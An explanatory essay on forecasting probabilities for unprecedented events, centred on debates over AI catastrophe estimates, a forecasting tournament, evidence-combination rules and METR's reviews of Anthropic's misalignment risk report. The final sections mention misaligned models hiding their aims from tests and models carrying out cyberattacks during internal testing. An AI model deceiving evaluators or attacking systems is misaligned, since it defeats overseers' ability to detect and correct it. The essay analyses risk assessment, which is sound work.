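A listener who knows only a system's forecast and its record can reasonably adopt the forecast as a credence, provided the new question seems exchangeable with the old ones. The record alone can't establish that it is. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% probability to each of 170 events, half about elections and half about wars, and 51 occurred. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, since 51 is 30% of 170. But if all 51 were war events, the rates were 0% for elections and 60% for wars, so 30% is a bad forecast for the next question of either kind.

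A forecaster's good record on one subject can be misleading on another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

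These misses are not independent. Todd attributes many of his own to a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. A forecaster who got that wrong would miss on revenue, mathematics and programming together, just as one polling error affects election forecasts in many states. The misses are good evidence that these forecasters expected AI to advance too slowly, but weaker evidence that they are poor judges of technology in general.

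*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 scenario by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted chatbots and AI agents. But most of his predictions about politics and culture were wrong, including a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines.

Forecasters can also struggle with a new kind of question on a familiar subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Causal questions are harder to score because if the Democrats win and the market crashes, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had lost. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore testing AI systems on a strategy game, which they can replay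 from the same point with one thing changed. This gives the AI systems a record on causal questions, but only about the game.

These records also give less support to long-range forecasts, because most of their questions were answered within months. Tetlock's findings on optimists and pessimists, and the bias in long-dated market prices, are reasons not to assume that short-range accuracy carries over. Testing 170 ten-year forecasts takes ten years, and AI companies release new models every few months, so the record would belong to a system that its makers had probably replaced many times.

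## Probabilities for events without precedent

Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked in time to give anyone a useful track record. If the event has never happened and no tested model covers it, there are no past cases or tested models to support the probability either. The example people argue about most is a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, whose probability they often call "p(doom)". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a recent estimate. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), a critical essay, collects others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says 10–20%, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky 95–100% and the investor Marc Andreessen 0%. The average among surveyed AI researchers is about 14%.

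### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

A forecaster can estimate a probability inductively, from a reference class of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a class always takes judgement, but think the choice matters far more in some fields than in others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses. For AI, people have proposed classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. Laplace's rule would give a probability based on the number of years without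 a catastrophe, but almost none of those years had advanced AI.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, after deducing that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can similarly use physics and data from thousands of small impacts to estimate how often giant asteroids strike. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that a machine would need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call that assumption far more tenuous, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

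That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" describes as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A judgement still needs inductive or deductive grounds, and a forecaster who gives only the number hides any grounds they have.

These arguments are about how well a probability of AI catastrophe is supported. They leave open what such a probability means, and a person who says "10%" may be reporting their credence quite accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such figures privately, but they argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

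A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty counts against low estimates as much as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which compares two probabilities they think nobody can estimate. They answer in general terms that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions. This is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't support low estimates any better than high ones.

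### Whether a record could expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't reveal a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same except when it is below 1%, when he states 1%. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, a tester would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

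The totals are this large because the forecasters behave identically on 99% of questions, and luck on those questions obscures the difference on the other 1%. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score. If the tester kept only the questions on which they differed, about 1,000 would be enough.

Large overestimates are even easier to detect. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will occur. If 1% were right, the probability that none would occur would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

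This kind of error can therefore be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But detecting it takes hundreds of independent low-probability questions that resemble the catastrophe, and nobody has such a list for human extinction.

### Whether the number is about the world

A Cosmos Institute essay contrasts p(doom) with an estimate by John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the same records. According to the essay, a 15% probability that AI will wipe out humanity is not a statement about the world, although it sounds like one.

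The argument is that a probability can describe the world only if it is a ratio taken from a collection of similar events. Human extinction has no such collection, so on this view a probability of extinction from AI measures the speaker's confidence. Confidence only has to be coherent, and 50% and 95% can both be coherent. No outcome would show which was right, so a reader learns nothing about AI from either figure.

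The first step assumes that objective probabilities are frequencies. Propensity theorists and followers of Lewis deny this, although they could not calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe either.

On the credence reading, "15%" describes the speaker, as the essay says. But the essay defines subjective probability as a degree of *rational* belief given the available evidence, which requires more than coherence. Ben's 0.01 for rain during a monsoon was coherent but would not be rational given the evidence. The essay does not discuss the possibility that "15%" might be a claim about what the evidence supports. Such a claim could be false whatever happens later.

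Its best point is that the evidence may not determine the probability precisely. A forecaster can move from 5% to 7.5% by swapping one story about how AI goes wrong for another, without contradicting any observation. If so, moderate permissivists would call 5% and 7.5% equally reasonable, though they could still call 95% unreasonable.

Outcomes can also be evidence against extreme forecasts. If AI became far more capable than people and no catastrophe followed for the rest of the century, that would favour a 5% forecast of catastrophe over a 95% forecast by 19 to one. A catastrophe would refute a forecast of 0%, although people could use that evidence only if some of them survived.

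The Cosmos Institute recommends making smaller claims that experiments can refute, such as whether a particular training method makes a model deceptive. Researchers already do this, and it gives them evidence. The institute concedes that such results don't by themselves determine how much to spend on AI safety and how much on preparing for pandemics.

### How people describe the event

Two people who give different probabilities of "doom" may not disagree, because they may mean different events. Someone who expects AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand people alive could give 90% for a catastrophe and nearly 0% for extinction. People may also have different periods in mind, such as the next ten years or the whole century. "AI could kill all humans" might describe what AI will be able to do or what it will do. No one could confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential while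 anyone survived, because a ruined civilisation might still recover.

The figure also depends on how people respond to the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it useful. A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by stating the event, the deadline and any assumptions about how people will respond.

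According to a more technical argument from 2026, a forecaster's probabilities can depend on language in a way that careful definitions can't remove. Even a forecaster with unlimited computing power and flawless Bayesian reasoning needs starting credences. One way to set them is to favour hypotheses that take little computer code to state, halving the credence for each extra binary digit. But the length of the code, and therefore the credence, depends on the programming language.

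Suppose there are only two hypotheses. On the first, advanced AIs will secretly pursue their own aims, and the probability of catastrophe is 90%. On the second, laws and markets will keep AI under control, and the probability is 1%. A language with ready-made terms for goals and deception might state the first hypothesis in five fewer digits, which makes it 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times as probable as the second. A language with ready-made terms for institutions might reverse this. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

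(32/33) × 0.90 + (1/33) × 0.01 = 0.87

in the first language, and

(1/33) × 0.90 + (32/33) × 0.01 = 0.04

in the second.

New evidence would normally bring these figures together, but if both hypotheses predict everything seen so far equally well, the figures stay at 87% and 4%. Another year without a catastrophe, for example, fits either hypothesis. People may even interpret the same news in opposite ways. When an AI finds thousands of software flaws, one person sees a new weapon and another sees a chance to fix the flaws.

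The proposed remedy is for the two sides to agree beforehand on how strongly some observable event would favor one hypothesis over the other. Suppose they agree that a test result is 100 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and the result then occurs. The figures become 90% and 68%, a much smaller gap.

Carnap's probabilities changed with vocabulary for a similar reason. The mathematics of the newer argument is sound, but its conclusion about AI depends on the premise that present evidence can't separate the rival hypotheses. That premise seems too strong. Views about AI risk also imply things researchers can already observe, such as how often today's models deceive their testers, how fast they improve and how companies respond to accidents. How far this evidence narrows the range of probabilities has to be settled case by case. On the credence reading, it is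 unsurprising that probabilities vary with language, though a chance, if there is one, would be the same in every language.

### The case for giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. Alexander first argues that percentages communicate likelihood more precisely than words. Engineers might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Mars by 2050, but they would say the same of Pluto or another galaxy. A space agency could sensibly plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and engineers can use percentages to tell it which they mean.

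Alexander also denies that such figures are arbitrary. The best forecasters are calibrated on one-off political events, so changing one of their 17% forecasts to 38% would make it a worse guide for anyone with money at stake. If a critic insists that 17% isn't really "the chance" of a president's impeachment, Alexander replies that the critic may call it something else and use it in the same way.

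This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only frequencies can be probabilities. But the 17% is useful because the forecasters have a record on comparable questions, and they have no such record for AI extinction. The Cosmos Institute adds that people can't treat an extinction estimate as a rough heuristic when someone challenges it and as a serious input when calculating how to spend money.

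Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than other probabilities. He thinks they still know enough to say something about the risk. For instance, they know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker. He also says that someone who knew nothing at all should answer 50%. This claim relies on the principle of indifference and shares its usual faults, but his main argument doesn't need it.

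Defenders of these figures also point out that people have to act and that their actions imply probabilities. Suppose a safety law would cost £1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing £200 billion. A government that compares expected costs should pass the law if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.5%. If it declines, it is acting as though the probability were lower, even if its ministers say the probability can't be known.

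Refusing to state a number therefore doesn't remove the need for a judgement. But the decision shows only whether the government puts the probability above or below 0.5%, and even that is uncertain if it rejected the law for some other reason, such as a concern for liberty. Acting on a probability also isn't evidence for it. The price Ben named for a rain ticket revealed his credence but didn't show that the credence was reasonable. The calculation can also justify too much. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero would justify any law, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's argument for believing in God.

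A further defence treats the figure as an average over rival views, or a probability of probabilities. Suppose Ana considers three views of AI:

| View | Ana's credence in the view | Probability of catastrophe on that view |
|---|---|---|
| AI will escape human control | 5% | 90% |
| AI will be powerful but mostly manageable | 65% | 1% |
| AI will stall | 30% | One in a million |

Her overall probability is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.01, plus a negligible amount, or about 5%. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the view she thinks least likely. If she then sees something three times as probable on that view as on the others, her figure rises to about 13%. Other people might agree with everything in the right-hand column and still reach 1% or 50% by weighting the views differently. Unlike the 5% figure alone, the table shows where they disagree. Her weights are credences, though, and averaging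 them gives them no further support.

Averages can mislead when people know very little. Suppose Carl doesn't know even the order of magnitude of a probability. He gives a credence of 10% to the range from one in ten billion to one in a billion, 10% to the next factor of ten, and so on up to 10% for the range from one in ten to certainty. His median is then one in 100,000, but his average is 4.3%. If he had started the scale at one in 10<sup>100</sup> and again spread his credence evenly, the average would have been 0.43%. Either average would be the coherent price for a bet, but a reader would be badly mistaken to take it for an estimate based on knowledge of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that proper scoring rules reward the average, although a forecaster's real opinion may be closer to the median.

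### The 2022 extinction tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring such figures closer together. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The long-range forecasts could not be checked until 2100, so for these the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers. This method encourages effort only if participants expect others to get closer to the truth by working harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for a subject with so little evidence.

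These were the estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and months of paid argument changed few minds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study with a wider gap, between a "concerned" group at 25% and a "sceptical" group at 0.1%. The concerned group gave weight to long theoretical arguments and to cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute had the two groups look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the disagreement. One of the best questions they found was expected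 to close only about 5% of the gap.

The two groups had largely shared their evidence and still disagreed by a factor of 250. A permissivist who called both reasonable would have to accept that the evidence allows almost any policy.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the AI progress that actually occurred:

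| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But one mistake about the speed of AI progress could explain all four, as with Todd's misses, and a single outcome would favour the experts by a factor of only two to four.

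The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if people trusted any of the extinction figures, it should be the superforecasters', because research had found superforecasters more accurate than specialists. The tournament's own results no longer support that preference, but they don't support trusting the specialists more either, since participants who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

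The AI results also mainly concern how fast AI advances. Suppose a superforecaster gives very advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 1% chance if it does, for a total extinction risk of 0.4%. Learning that such AI is certain to arrive would raise the total to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' median. The rest of the gap comes from what people expect the AI to do, and scores on mathematics problems are little evidence of that.

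### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the disagreement comes from asking for a single number. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die. They have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the three unseen sides, while a single estimate based on the sides they have seen would be 1/3.

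In the theory that Lohn recommends, 1/6 is the *Belief* in a star, which measures the evidence for it. The *Plausibility* is 4/6, which is 1 minus the evidence against it. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. When there is no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability. The pair resembles an interval-valued probability, but Lohn warns that the two numbers aren't always bounds on a probability.

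Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it. Evidence of 0.25 for and 0.75 against gives 25%, but so does 0.001 for and 0.003 against, even though someone with so little evidence is almost entirely ignorant. The concerned and sceptical groups could even have had the same Belief in a catastrophe and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it.

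Suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

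| What the remainder represents | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

These rules are for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging, which gives about 17% here if neither expert is ignorant of anything.

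The method requires people to say what they mean by "15%", but it still relies on starting assumptions. Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert because it in effect starts from 50%, so both 15% and 20% count as evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts had each started from 1%, and reached 15% and 20% using separate evidence, Bayes' rule would give a combined figure of 81%.

Plausibility also has a weakness as a guide to action, because any claim that nobody has investigated can score close to 1. Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that officials should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. He advises officials to keep asking how probable a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it.

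### METR's review of a "low" risk

Companies that build AI now have to make judgements of this kind about particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Its central claims use words instead of percentages. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this, based on earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the training of the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic calls the danger "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

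Whether four such grounds add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the grounds were independent and a reader started from 50%, they would together lower the probability to about 2%. If they all shared a flaw, for example because a misaligned model could hide its aims from every test, the probability might stay near 20%.

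The ratings do change in response to events. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of them from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an October assessment of the argument, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low. But they thought so mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed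 a higher risk.

A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if it would probably have appeared even if the risk were high. Suppose an assessment concludes "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low and in 80% of cases where it is high. The conclusion "low" then favours low risk by a ratio of only about 1.2 to one.

The review itself was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

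Evidence that depends on what a model can't do becomes weaker as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much greater access to Anthropic's data and again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.
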